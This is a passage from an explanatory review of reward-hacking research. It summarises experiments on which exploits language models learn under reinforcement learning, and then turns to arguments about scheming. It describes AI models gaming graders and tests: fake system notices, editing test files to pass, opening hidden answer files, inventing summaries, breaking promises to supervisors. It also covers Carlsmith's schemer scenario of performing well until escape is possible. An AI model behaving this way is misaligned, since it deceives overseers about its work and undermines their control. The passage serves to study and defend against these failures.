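- 24 runs combined four judges, three starting policies, and either hard or easy problems.
- Nine runs used the other three judges, with hard problems only.
- Three control runs used a policy that had seen no exploits in fine-tuning.

Every ten steps, the experimenters collected 200 answers to separate test problems. They defined an exploit's onset as the first of two consecutive tests in which its share of wrong but accepted answers was at least five percentage points above its starting level.

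### Which exploit came first

Twelve runs reached this threshold, and in all 12 the first exploit had the highest exposure. It also had the highest acceptance rate in six runs and the highest propensity in two. In five runs it had neither, like exploit B in the table.

Lyu and colleagues also checked how well each measure separated exploits that reached the threshold from those that did not. Each score below is the chance that the measure ranks a randomly chosen exploit that reached the threshold above one that did not, across the 24 runs with the first four judges.

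| Measure | Correct first exploit in 12 runs | Separation score |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 | 0.974 |
| Acceptance rate | 6 | 0.937 |
| Propensity | 2 | 0.847 |

Acceptance rate does well on the separation score because it rules out any exploit the judge never accepts. It is less useful for choosing among the remaining exploits.

A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers poorly predicted whether policies would exploit it. One judge, a fine-tuned version of another, graded ordinary answers more accurately (97.9% against 93.3%) but accepted a lone brace as correct on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original. On hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in only one.

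In four further runs, Lyu and colleagues simulated a repair by automatically rejecting one exploit. In two runs they blocked the exploit with the highest acceptance rate, and the same exploit came first as before. In the other two they blocked the exploit that had previously come first, which delayed the first onset by only 10 and 20 steps before another exploit took over. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in three of the four runs, while acceptance rate predicted it in none.

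Exploits made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples in the main runs, which was artificial. Lyu and colleagues therefore ran six more with only two exploits each, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose pairs in which one exploit had the higher propensity and the other the higher acceptance rate. The exploit with the higher exposure came first every time. The table shows one of the two runs for each pair, with propensity, acceptance rate and exposure in that order.

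| Judge | First exploit | Other exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim of advanced analysis: 2.1%, 61%, 3.3 | Claim of a proof: 0.6%, 90%, 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Lone brace: 2.5%, 69%, 4.3 | "Thought process:": 0.7%, 86%, 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim of a proof: 1.4%, 90%, 3.2 | Fake system notice: 1.9%, 30%, 1.4 |

In one pair the claim of a proof lost, and in another it won. The judge and the claim's acceptance rate were the same in both pairs, but its propensity and its competitor were different.

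### When exploitation starts

If an exploit takes over after collecting a roughly fixed number of rewards, doubling its exposure should halve the wait. Across the 12 main runs with exploitation, the onset was close to proportional to 1/exposure. The fitted line was

log(onset step) = 5.64 − 1.03 × log(exposure),

with natural logarithms. On its own, exploit B from the earlier example would take off at about step 99, A at about step 135 and C at about step 389, after a 300-step run had ended. These are rough estimates, and the 90% range for B runs from about step 53 to step 185.

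In the main runs, the number of rewards for exploits before onset ranged from 234 to 804, and these rewards accumulated faster as training made the exploits more common. In the six runs with two exploits, onset always fell within the predicted range, at 62% to 73% of the step given by the central estimate.

No exploit in the main runs had an onset with an exposure below 1.92. Of the 21 runs that used hard problems and fine-tuned exploits, 13 had an exploit above this level, and 12 of those had an onset. None of the other eight runs did. The level depends on the run length and the definition of onset, so it is not a general safety limit.

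Exposure also doesn't account for how often the judge accepts the policy's other answers. On hard problems, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of all responses at the start. Exploit A has an acceptance rate of 20%, so it would do no better than the average response, and GRPO would hardly reinforce it despite its exposure of 2.0. A similar problem explains the failed prediction in the blocking experiment. The exploit predicted to win there never became common, and its acceptance rate was 30%, barely above the 26% for all of the starting policy's answers.

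To account for this, Lyu and colleagues tried a second score,

propensity × (acceptance − q₀) / √(q₀ × (1 − q₀)),

where q₀ is the share of the starting policy's answers that the judge accepts. It also named the first exploit in all 12 main runs with exploitation, and its separation score was higher, at 0.993. However, it too missed in the blocking experiment, where it ranked the actual winner second.

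### Later takeovers and hard problems

In three of the six runs with two exploits, the second exploit reached the threshold 10, 20 or 130 steps after the first and had replaced it by the end. Whenever a second exploit reached the threshold, including in the main and blocking runs, it had a higher acceptance rate than the first.

This happens because the group's average acceptance rate is close to 90% once most responses use B, so A now does much worse than average. C, with an acceptance rate of 95%, does slightly better than average and can still become more common, but only if the policy still produces it. Initial exposure therefore predicts which exploit appears first, while acceptance rate matters more for which one persists.

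All the exploitation in the main runs happened on hard problems, which the original model solved once or twice in eight attempts. In seven of the 12 pairs of runs that differed only in difficulty, exploitation occurred only in the run on hard problems, and in no pair did it occur only in the run on easy problems. Some exploits on easy problems did not spread despite exposures as high as 9.4.

At the start of training, the vulnerable judges accepted 19% to 23% of responses to hard problems and 61% to 67% of responses to easy ones. A rewarded exploit therefore had an average advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems and 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones. The two sets of problems also came from different sources, so the comparison does not completely isolate the effect of difficulty.

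### Where propensity comes from

Lyu and colleagues' evidence comes from one small model, one kind of task and 14 known exploits. A larger model might find others that the detectors would miss. The 33 main runs with added exploits started from only three policies, although each run with two exploits started from its own.

The most important limit is that no exploit took off in the three control runs, which had no added exploits. At their natural propensities, all 14 exploits together would have had an exposure below 0.03, even if a judge had accepted every one. The experiment therefore shows which exploit wins once propensities are high enough, but not how they get that high.

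Fine-tuning data can raise them by accident. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gave models a number puzzle as a small programming task. The model had to write a formula that combined given numbers to reach a target, and it could edit both the solution file and the test file. It earned the reward if the test passed, so it could cheat by changing the target or making the test always return true. A separate check recorded whether it had really solved the puzzle.

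Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models directly with reinforcement learning, and two learned to cheat, so a model's natural propensity to cheat is sometimes high enough for reinforcement learning to amplify it. They then fine-tuned the others on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini before applying reinforcement learning. They kept only solutions that passed the test, but successful cheating also passed and made up about 1.2% of the data. After fine-tuning, the models still cheated at a rate close to zero. During reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B came to cheat on 80% to 90% of puzzles, and they cheated on more than 96% in the final evaluation.

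The fine-tuning also changed the models in other ways, so Khalifa and colleagues ran a more controlled test on three smaller models. They kept the data at 2,000 examples and varied only the share that cheated. Models trained with 10% or 20% cheating examples started to cheat earlier than those trained with 5%. In Llama-3.2-3B, the cheating rate eventually reached about 80% with all three shares. In Qwen2.5-3B, it reached about 19% with the 5% share and about 45% to 52% with the higher shares. Since the amount of data and training was the same, this is good evidence that the cheating examples caused the difference.

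Llama3.1-8B almost never cheated, even after fine-tuning on the same data that led two other models of similar size to cheat nearly all the time. The share of exploits in the training data therefore can't replace a measurement of how often the resulting policy produces them.

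## How task difficulty and exploit difficulty change the outcome

An exploit with the same propensity and acceptance rate can take over in one training run but not another, because the outcome also depends on how hard the task is to solve honestly. In experiments by Lyu and colleagues, for example, exploits took over only on hard problems.

In those experiments, an exploit and a correct answer were alternative ways to earn the same reward. Many training scores instead add up several terms. A response can then do the task and also earn an unintended bonus, so different tasks are risky.

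### A hidden reward for one word

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes experiments with a score of this kind. The company trained Llama 3.2-1B-Instruct, a language model with about a billion weights, for 100 steps with a batch size of 128. A typical prompt asked for a short text about the benefits of exercise and listed nine requirements, such as exactly five sentences, no commas and no capital letters. A program checked these requirements to give the visible reward. It also looked for a keyword, usually "silver", that the prompt never mentioned. The score was

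combined reward = (1 − w) × visible reward + w × hidden reward,

where the hidden reward is 1 if the keyword appears and 0 otherwise, and w is its weight. Adding the keyword is an artificial exploit, but a program can detect it with certainty.

Prime Intellect explains its results as "competing gradients", meaning that each training step carries little information and the model mostly learns from whichever reward still separates better responses from worse ones. GRPO's arithmetic shows how this can happen. Suppose w is 0.2 and one response in a group of eight contains the keyword. If all eight have the same visible score, only the keyword makes their rewards differ, and the response that contains it gets an advantage of 2.65. If the visible scores have a standard deviation of 0.25 and are unrelated to the keyword, that advantage falls to about 0.83 on average. The effect of equal visible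 scores is the same whether every response succeeds or every response fails.

This dilution comes from dividing by the group's standard deviation. Without that step, a flat task score would not strengthen the push towards the keyword, although the two rewards could still pull the same weights in different directions.

### How rare the keyword was

For one set of runs, Prime Intellect dropped the requirements and asked for a story about an ancient forest. Each run rewarded a different word. The table gives the share of stories that contained the word before training and the training step at which half of the stories did.

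| Keyword | Share before training | Steps to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | not reached by step 100 (47.7%) |
| copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| whisper | 83.59% | 0 |

"Forgotten" was 25 times as common as "copper" at the start but reached 50% only about four times as fast. Each doubling of the starting share saved about 12 steps between "copper" and "midnight", and about three between "midnight" and "forgotten". These figures mostly suggest the opposite of Prime Intellect's description, which is that the relationship flattens below 1%.

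The lowest shares are also uncertain. All six percentages match whole numbers of stories out of 640: "Tuesday" would appear in one, "copper" in two and "ocean" in three. If the percentages come from a sample of that size, the true frequency of "Tuesday" could be anywhere from about 1 in 25,000 to 1 in 115.

Prime Intellect concludes that rarity delays an exploit but doesn't prevent it. The runs support this for words that the model sometimes writes. But a word that appears in 1 in 25,000 responses would probably never appear in 100 batches of 128, so a short run could easily end without it.

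The words also differed in how well they suited the story. "Copper" fitted easily, as in "copper key", and rewarding it hardly changed the rest of the vocabulary. Rewarding "Tuesday" led the model to write a different kind of story. The share of stories containing "iron" rose by 20 percentage points and the share containing "seven" rose by 12, while "crystal" and "lantern" became less common.

### Tasks that are too easy or too hard

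Prime Intellect then kept "silver" as the keyword and changed how the program calculated the visible reward.

| Visible reward | Its course during training | Steps until half the responses contained "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| Pass every check | stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Pass the easiest check, the only one active | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Pass any one check | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average of all checks | rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
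| Average of seven checks | rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

The exploit spread fastest when the visible task was too hard for the model, next fastest when the model had already mastered the task, and most slowly when it could still improve. That order fits the competition account, but the evidence is weak. Onset differed by 19 steps between the two tasks with room for improvement, and the faster of these was only seven steps behind the slower of the two mastered tasks. Prime Intellect gives one onset per setting, and *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) found that onset varies substantially between repeated runs of the same training recipe. A task of moderate difficulty only delayed the exploit, which passed 50% within 100 steps in every setting.

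Easy tasks protected the policy in Lyu and colleagues' experiments but not in these. An exploit that replaces a correct answer gains nothing when the correct answer already passes. A bonus for "silver", however, raises the score of even a perfect response, and once every response is perfect, it is the only way to raise the score further. Developers therefore need to know whether an exploit replaces a correct answer or adds to its score before they treat an easy task as safe.

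Prime Intellect also tried to block the exploit by adding a rule that no word could contain the letter "v", which "silver" does. The exploit spread faster. Many common words contain a "v", so the rule made the visible task harder and kept its score low. The rule was also a weak deterrent. If the visible reward is the average of ten checks, failing one lowers the total reward by (1 − w)/10, which is less than the bonus w whenever w is above 1/11. A response that already contains "have" or "improve" loses nothing more by adding "silver".

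Telling the model not to write about metals or metallic colours also made the exploit take over earlier, at step 41 instead of step 64, and at step 53 instead of step 66 in a model with 3 billion weights. Prime Intellect suggests that mentioning metals made "silver" more likely despite the "do not". Comparing how often the untrained model writes "silver" with and without the instruction would test this directly. Telling the models they could optimise for any scoring pattern had inconsistent effects. The exploit took over at step 51 in the smaller model but had not taken over by step 100 in the larger one.

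All these results come from models with 1 to 3 billion weights and a planted exploit that takes one word. Prime Intellect sells hosted training and published the experiments to launch a programme of free training credits for similar work, so it has a commercial interest in presenting small, cheap runs as informative.

### Discovery, execution and willingness

Writing "silver" takes no searching and no skill, and it breaks no rule that the model knows of. Most exploits are harder in at least one of three ways. The model has to come across the opportunity (discovery), be able to carry it out (execution), and choose it over the honest approach (willingness). Propensity is the product of the three:

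propensity = chance of discovery × chance of using it once discovered × chance of success once tried.

Two exploits with equal propensities can therefore respond differently to training. Suppose a model finds exploit A in 2% of its attempts and uses it in 90% of those cases, while it finds exploit B in 90% of its attempts but uses it in only 2% of those cases. If both exploits always succeed when used, each has a propensity of 1.8%. Training that makes the model use every exploit it finds, without improving its search, raises A's propensity to 2% and B's to 90%.

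Prime Intellect varied the difficulty of the honest task and, by changing the keyword, the chance of discovering the exploit. It barely tested execution or willingness.

### Which judge biases a policy finds first

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied discovery and execution during training. (This is not the group that repaired a biased reward model.) Their environment, CHERRL, builds a known bias into the reward. One language model judges each response against a rubric, or list of criteria, to give a clean score. A second adds a bonus of 0.5 if the response contains a specific irrelevant feature. The features were particular words, a fixed layout, friendly closing phrases and self-praise.

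Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on two sets of tasks, VerInstruct (following instructions) and HealthBench (medical questions). They defined onset as the first step at which two measures had both passed their thresholds: the average gap between the biased and clean scores, and the share of top-scoring responses that contained the feature. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common result.

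To explain the onsets, they calculated an odds ratio from the first 60 steps. This is the odds that a good response contained the feature, divided by the odds that a poor one did. A ratio below 1 means the feature was more common in poor responses.

| Task and rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Onset (step) |
|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| VerInstruct, layout | 0.86 | 301 |
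| VerInstruct, particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| HealthBench, particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench, friendly closing | 1.02 | 68 |

In the other two combinations, friendly closings on VerInstruct and layout on HealthBench, the policy never took up the exploit.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the task reward affects how soon the policy finds a bias, here a bonus for responses that contain a particular feature. The task reward reinforces the feature if good responses already tend to contain it, and discourages it if poor responses do.

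Within each task, a higher odds ratio always went with an earlier onset, which would happen by chance about once in 36 times. The comparison between tasks is less convincing. Wang and colleagues say the relationship held when they repeated two of the combinations with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0. But at both bonus sizes, the layout feature on VerInstruct had a higher odds ratio than the word feature on HealthBench (0.88 against 0.79, and 0.95 against 0.87) and an onset more than 180 steps later. The odds ratio also doesn't measure how common a feature is, and the researchers think rarity explains why no exploitation occurred in two combinations.

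The model's ability to produce an exploit affected how quickly it spread after onset. Most of the exploits spread quickly, but the layout exploit took about 140 steps to grow from 20% to 30% of responses. When Wang and colleagues asked the original model to produce each feature, it succeeded in only 66% of attempts for the layout, compared with at least 95% for the other three. Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 moved the layout exploit's onset from step 316 to step 262 but did not speed up its later growth. A larger reward apparently could not make up for the model's difficulty in producing the layout, although the evidence comes from only one hard feature.

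Collecting the bonus hurt the model's performance on the task, even though the bonus was added to the task reward. Training on HealthBench without a bonus raised the model's score from 42.8 to 47.4. With a bonus for self-praise, the score fell to 36.1.

### Hiding the exploit

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, varied the difficulty of an exploit for models that had already finished training. The models played Wordle, in which a player has a few guesses to find a secret five-letter word. They could also browse a simulated file system that contained the answer, and the software recorded whether they opened that file. There were six levels of difficulty:

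- Level 0: the prompt gives the file's location.
- Level 1: the file is in the starting folder among decoys, so the model has to list the contents.
- Level 2: the file is one folder down.
- Level 3: the file is two folders down, with decoys at every level.
- Level 4: there are more folders and decoys.
- Level 5: the file is also encrypted, and the key is in a separate folder.

Levels 1 to 4 make the exploit progressively harder to discover, and level 5 also makes it harder to carry out. Roth and colleagues ran five models 30 times at each level and found that the models opened the file less often as the difficulty rose. Qwen3.6-plus and Kimi K2.5 opened it every time at level 0 and never at any higher level.

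Those two models dropped from 100% to 0% because they failed to find the file. They opened it whenever they knew where it was, so their zeros do not show that they were unwilling to cheat. Level 0 is an imperfect measure of willingness, though, since a model might reasonably take a file's location in its prompt as permission to read it. The rates were also above zero in a broader test with 11 games and the file one folder down, where Qwen3.6-plus opened it in 12% of trajectories and Kimi K2.5 in 1.8%.

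A model can also discover an exploit once and keep using it. Roth and colleagues had three of the models play ten games of Wordle in a row with memory of the earlier games. The models often needed several games to find the answer file, but once they had used it, they almost always used it again.

Making exploits harder can reduce how often models use them without making the task harder to solve honestly. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, restricting access to files and tightening the checks cut the average exploit rate of 13 models from 6.5% to 0.8%, with no significant loss of task success.

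### Harder tasks without training

Roth and colleagues also made the honest task harder while leaving the exploits in place. They cut the guesses allowed in Wordle from six to two, raised the number of disks in the Tower of Hanoi from three to seven, and shuffled a sliding-tile puzzle more thoroughly. Across most models and games, exploitation increased with difficulty.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* gives a similar result for office and programming work. The harder versions had more data, decoys and tighter limits, and the median number of tool calls in an honest solution rose from 12 to 23, while the opportunities for exploits stayed the same. Exploit rates rose in all 13 models. The rate for OpenAI's o3 rose from 11.8% to 19.6%, and the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 0% to 1.8%, although the Claude increase is too small to be reliable by itself.

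In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) found the same pattern in 89 coding and command-line tasks. Their evidence on this point is weaker because they inferred difficulty from how long the models took instead of setting it themselves.

Competing gradients cannot explain these increases directly, because the models were not being trained during the tests. Earlier training may have taught the models to look for shortcuts when honest work is going badly. They may also explore more when they are stuck, in which case difficulty would make them find more exploits as well as make them more willing to use them.

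### Willingness

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* comes closer to isolating willingness because it varied only the warning in the prompt. A folder with the solution and the tests was equally easy to reach in every condition. Without a warning, GPT-5.6 Sol opened the planted files in 34.5% of tasks. A general request to avoid unintended solutions reduced this to 15.9%, and a warning about an unspecified information leak reduced it to 5.7%. When the prompt forbade the use of solution or test files, the rate was zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened the files in 47.7% of tasks without a warning and 59.8% with the general request. It still opened them in 16.3% of tasks when the prompt told it not to read the folder.

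The general request is the most realistic condition because a developer who could name the exploit could usually remove it. The models that received these warnings also had fixed weights, but in Prime Intellect's runs, training continued under the instruction about metals, so the reward for "silver" could gradually override that instruction.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* examines whether training changes a model's willingness to use exploits. Its eight settings offer exploits that take little skill. In one, a model has to summarise several articles, but one of the files is empty, and a grading script checks only that every summary exists and has the right format. The model games the specification if it invents a summary for the empty file.

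The experimenters compared four pairs of open-weight models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The rate of gaming rose in every pair, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. Across the pairs, the average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found a larger difference between two models built on the same base, with exploit rates of 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had far more reinforcement learning. The two models also differed in other parts of their training, so reinforcement learning may not account for the whole gap.

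Some of the increase probably comes from models getting better at carrying out the tasks. Before the reasoning training, models struggled to make progress in the more complicated settings, including the one with the missing article, and a model has to get far enough to submit a summary before it can submit a false one. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of exploits that earned rewards during training from the effect of learning to reason at length.

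Giving a trained model more time to reason had a weaker effect. All six models gamed the specification more often at high effort than at low effort, but the error bars overlapped for three of them, and every model had at least one setting in which the rate fell. Two Claude models could also answer without reasoning, and they then gamed the specification at least as often as at any other effort level. Long reasoning may help a model find a complicated exploit, but these models could use easy exploits without it.

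## Counting arguments about what goals training produces

Exploit rates measure a model's behaviour but not its goals. A model may do honest work because it shares its developers' goals, because its goal is a high score, or because a high score helps it reach some other goal. All three can produce identical behaviour in training. Some researchers predict which kind of goal training will produce by counting the possible goals of each kind, which amounts to applying the volume proposal to goals.

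### Carlsmith's argument

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) asks how likely training is to produce a schemer, a model that performs well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power later. Such a model has to understand how its training works and have a goal that extends beyond the episode, the period over which training rewards it.

Suppose a model's goal is to prove as many theorems as possible over the next century. If it neglects its assigned tasks to work on theorems, training will probably change its goal, so it may prove more theorems by performing the tasks well until it has more freedom. The same reasoning applies to a model whose goal is to cover the Earth in statues. If performing well is a good strategy for gaining power, a very wide variety of goals will lead to high scores. Models that score well without scheming need more specific goals, such as doing what the developers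 intended or getting a high reward in each episode.

The essay *counting arguments in ai safety* gives the general form of this reasoning. If a space contains many more Xs than Ys, a draw from it will probably be an X unless there is a strong reason to expect a Y. The strict version treats every goal that leads to high scores as equally likely, so that

P(schemer) = number of schemer-like goals / number of all goals that score well.

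The counting argument uses the guess-and-check formula with numbers of goals in place of volumes. With a million schemer-like goals and ten others, the formula gives a 99.999% probability that training produces a schemer-like goal.

Carlsmith puts more weight on a weaker version, which he calls hazy. He argues that there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still score well, so scheming deserves substantial probability unless someone can explain why training would avoid it. This version has no formula, and he presents his overall estimate of about 25% as a subjective probability that also takes account of several arguments against scheming. The estimate is for a model that is somewhat better than humans, pursues its goals coherently, understands its situation and has had standard training on long, varied tasks.

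### Simple goals and costly strategies

A wide choice of goals might also help schemers because, if training favours simple solutions and any of a million goals would do, it can settle on one of the simplest. Carlsmith thinks this advantage probably exists but gives it little weight. Any capable model has to represent ideas such as honesty, human values and reward in detail, whatever its goal. A schemer can therefore be simpler only in the part of the network that makes one of these ideas its goal. A 20-bit label can pick out any of a million ideas, so the difference is at most about 20 bits.

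Scheming also takes extra reasoning. A schemer has to work out from its long-term goal that it should perform well now, and it has to look for chances to escape or defect. Other models can put that effort into the task. Carlsmith guesses that this disadvantage substantially outweighs the benefit of a simpler goal.

Suppose, in the formula L + N × c that Marty and colleagues applied to colours and shapes, that scheming shortens the description (L) by 20 bits. Over a million training examples (N), the extra reasoning outweighs that saving if it adds more than 0.00002 bits per example (c). Even a tiny loss of performance could therefore decide the outcome, but only if it affects the score. Carlsmith allows that the effect of the extra reasoning might be negligible compared with everything else that influences training.

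Developers could put scheming models at a greater disadvantage by training them under time pressure, making them reason in text that people can read, or making real chances to escape hard to tell from traps. Training also works against scheming early on, because a model that does not yet understand its situation loses reward whenever it pursues a long-term goal at the expense of its task.

The goal a model ends up with also depends on the path of training. Once the model understands its situation, the easiest way for training to raise its score may be to move its goal to the nearest one that earns full reward. If schemer-like goals are very common, one of them may be close by. However, it is unclear whether every small step gradient descent takes from an honest goal to a schemer's goal would improve the score. Schaper and Louis found a similar obstacle in RNA, where mutations from one starting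 shape could not directly reach some shapes that were common overall.

### The objection from overfitting

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, argue that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks nearly always overfit, fitting the training data but failing on new data. A network that generalises has to compute a fairly specific function, whereas one that overfits can do almost anything on new data. If training were equally likely to find each of the 2^64 functions that pass the test suite in the earlier example, it would find the one correct function about once in 18 quintillion attempts.

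Real networks routinely generalise, and experiments with random weights suggest that simple functions take up far more volume than their number implies. Belrose and Pope apply the same objection to the hazy version of the counting argument. They argue that there also seem to be many ways to overfit, but anyone who gave overfitting substantial probability for that reason would have been wrong.

The comparison with overfitting is a strong objection to counting functions or goals equally, but it does not show that schemers are rare. An overfitted network gives wrong answers on ordinary test data, while a schemer gives good answers for as long as they serve its purpose. So the fact that networks usually generalise is little evidence of which of two motives lies behind their good answers. The coin game is a closer parallel, because its agent generalised well to new levels of the same kind but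 had still learned the wrong rule.

### The principle of indifference

Belrose and Pope also object to the equal probabilities themselves. These rest on the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities should get the same probability if nothing favours one over another. But the probabilities then depend on how someone describes the possibilities.

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen illustrated this with a factory that makes cubes of unknown size, with sides up to one metre long. If every length is equally likely, the chance that a cube's side is at most half a metre is 1/2. But one could just as well treat every face area as equally likely, which gives 1/4, or every volume, which gives 1/8.

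The probability that a counting argument gives depends on how the goals are divided. "Build statues" can count as one goal or as thousands, one for each size and material. "Do what the user wants" also splits into many goals, depending on how you decide what a user wants. If every goal on a list is treated as equally likely, a list of 999 schemer-like goals and one intended goal gives a 99.9% chance of scheming, while a list of three motives (helping people, getting reward and gaining power) gives a one in three chance.

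Belrose and Pope also doubt that a network contains a goal as a separate part that training could swap for another. They think the behaviours come first and people attribute goals to the system afterwards. If they are right, there is no list of goals for training to draw from. Carlsmith's argument does not depend entirely on goals being separate parts. He considers models whose goals are a tangle of habits and impulses, and points out that training might keep changing those goals even after a model starts to scheme, which would make scheming less worthwhile.

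### Counting programs instead of goals

Carlsmith welcomed the challenge and replied that experiments remain the most promising source of evidence about scheming. Another reply was that networks avoid overfitting because people worked hard to find designs and training methods that prevent it. Nobody has yet done the same for scheming, so the success with overfitting may not carry over. *Neural Redshift* partly supports this reply, because a network without the usual bias towards simple functions was practically useless when trained.

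Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, argued for counting the programs or weight settings that produce each kind of model, rather than the goals or functions. Simple functions then count for more, and the count no longer predicts overfitting. The question becomes whether schemers have shorter descriptions than models whose goals match their developers' goals.

This fixes the argument's logic but does not give a probability. Suppose an intended goal takes 30 bits to describe, there are 1,000 schemer-like goals, and each extra bit halves a goal's weight.

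| Description length of each schemer-like goal | Chance of a schemer |
|---|---|
| 30 bits | 99.9% |
| 40 bits | 49.4% |
| 50 bits | 0.1% |

Changing the programming language can easily shift the lengths by ten bits, so the result could be almost anything. Nobody knows how many bits a goal takes up in a network's weights, either.

The result also depends on how quickly weight falls with complexity. With the slope of 0.13 that Dingle and colleagues reported for plant-drawing rules, the middle row of the table would be 99.8% instead of 49.4%.

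Researchers could try to measure the volumes directly, as Scherlis and Belrose did for other networks. But they would need a trained schemer to start from, and they might not recognise one because schemers behave well in tests that aim to reveal their motives.

None of the replies provides these quantities. The replies identify a more defensible thing to count, but Carlsmith's 25% is still a judgement that nobody can check by calculation.

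### Seeking reward as such

Reward-seeking is easier to test experimentally than scheming. A reward-seeker tries to do whatever its grader rewards. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* calls this a natural hypothesis because getting reward is a simple goal that requires no unnecessary strategic reasoning. A reward-seeker therefore avoids the main disadvantage that Carlsmith expects schemers to have. The essay adds that several related motives are also simple and require no unnecessary strategic reasoning, so there is still more than one goal to consider.

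Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, measured this motive in OpenAI's o3, a model trained with a large amount of reinforcement learning. They tested checkpoints, copies saved at different stages of one training run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. In one example, a user asked for a random odd number while a stray block of data suggested that a grader rewarded even ones. A late checkpoint reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4.

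Models' open reasoning about graders is an incomplete guide to what their actions aim at. In the accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, two o3 checkpoints were tested for reward-seeking. They reasoned openly about graders in 30% to 32% of the transcripts, but aimed their final actions at the grader in 39% to 42%. Models can also recognise a test, and one chose the user's preference because it expected graders to reward that choice.

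Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the model's beliefs through fine-tuning rather than through the prompt. They trained it on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, that described what the grader rewards. The documents did not describe how AI systems behave, to avoid giving the model an example to copy.

Early versions of the test were flawed because different motives could produce the same behavior. If a model starts writing list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in Python, after reading that the grader likes them, it may want to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like them too. In the early tests, a model that had learned to please OpenAI's leadership adopted comprehensions after reading that EU law required them, because it concluded that the leadership must support the law.

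The solution was to set two authorities against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader wants comprehensions and users want ordinary loops, while a second copy learns the reverse. The measure is

grader gap = rate of comprehensions in the first copy − rate of comprehensions in the second.

If the rates are 70% and 30%, the gap is 40 percentage points in favor of the grader. A negative gap means the model follows the users more often.

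To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to please users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each version sided with the authority it had learned to please. They also tested a version that Redwood Research had trained to hack rewards. Its average grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. A second model, Kimi K2.5, had learned reward hacking less thoroughly, and its gap changed far less.

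### The motive grew during training

Across 14 coding tests, later o3 checkpoints sided more often with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. The model's choices changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two other authorities. Training had therefore made it more responsive to graders rather than to authorities in general.

In the most serious test, which concerned honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then discovered that it could not finish the task without it. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded finishing tasks and a leadership that wanted honesty. In the other set, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted tasks finished.

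| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded completion | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The odds of a broken promise were higher when the model believed the grader rewarded completion than when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, by a factor of about 2 at the early checkpoint and 68 at the late one. The late checkpoint broke its promise almost as often before reading any documents as when it believed the grader rewarded completion, so the change in its behaviour came from the belief that the grader rewarded honesty. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents made the model more honest, probably because both drew attention to honesty.

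This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can strengthen reward-seeking, although it comes from one training run and mostly from coding tasks. Højmark and colleagues also cannot rule out that some difference between the documents favoured one authority. The measure cannot show how common schemers are, because a schemer that pursues reward for now would follow the grader, as would a model that pursues reward for its own sake.

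### How a trait spreads without being rewarded

No grader in these runs had to reward an interest in graders for that interest to spread. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyses such changes with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology. Let s measure how strongly a response shows some trait, and let w be the response's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. If the set of prompts stays the same, then

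change in the average trait = covariance of w and s.

The covariance is positive when responses with more of the trait tend to gain probability. Suppose 30% of a model's responses include reasoning about the grader, and a training step makes those responses 20% more likely. Their share rises to 36%, whether the reasoning caused the higher rewards or just accompanied them.

The first experiment in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* used an artificial policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. Rewards depended on a hidden quality of the actions. The actions also had a trait that was correlated with this quality but did not affect the reward. After training with GRPO, the trait was more common if the correlation was positive and less common if it was negative. Further experiments tested how well the equation tracked traits in small language models.

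The Price equation explains a change after someone has measured the covariance, but it does not predict a whole training run by itself because the covariance can change as the policy changes.

### Why varied training favours general strategies

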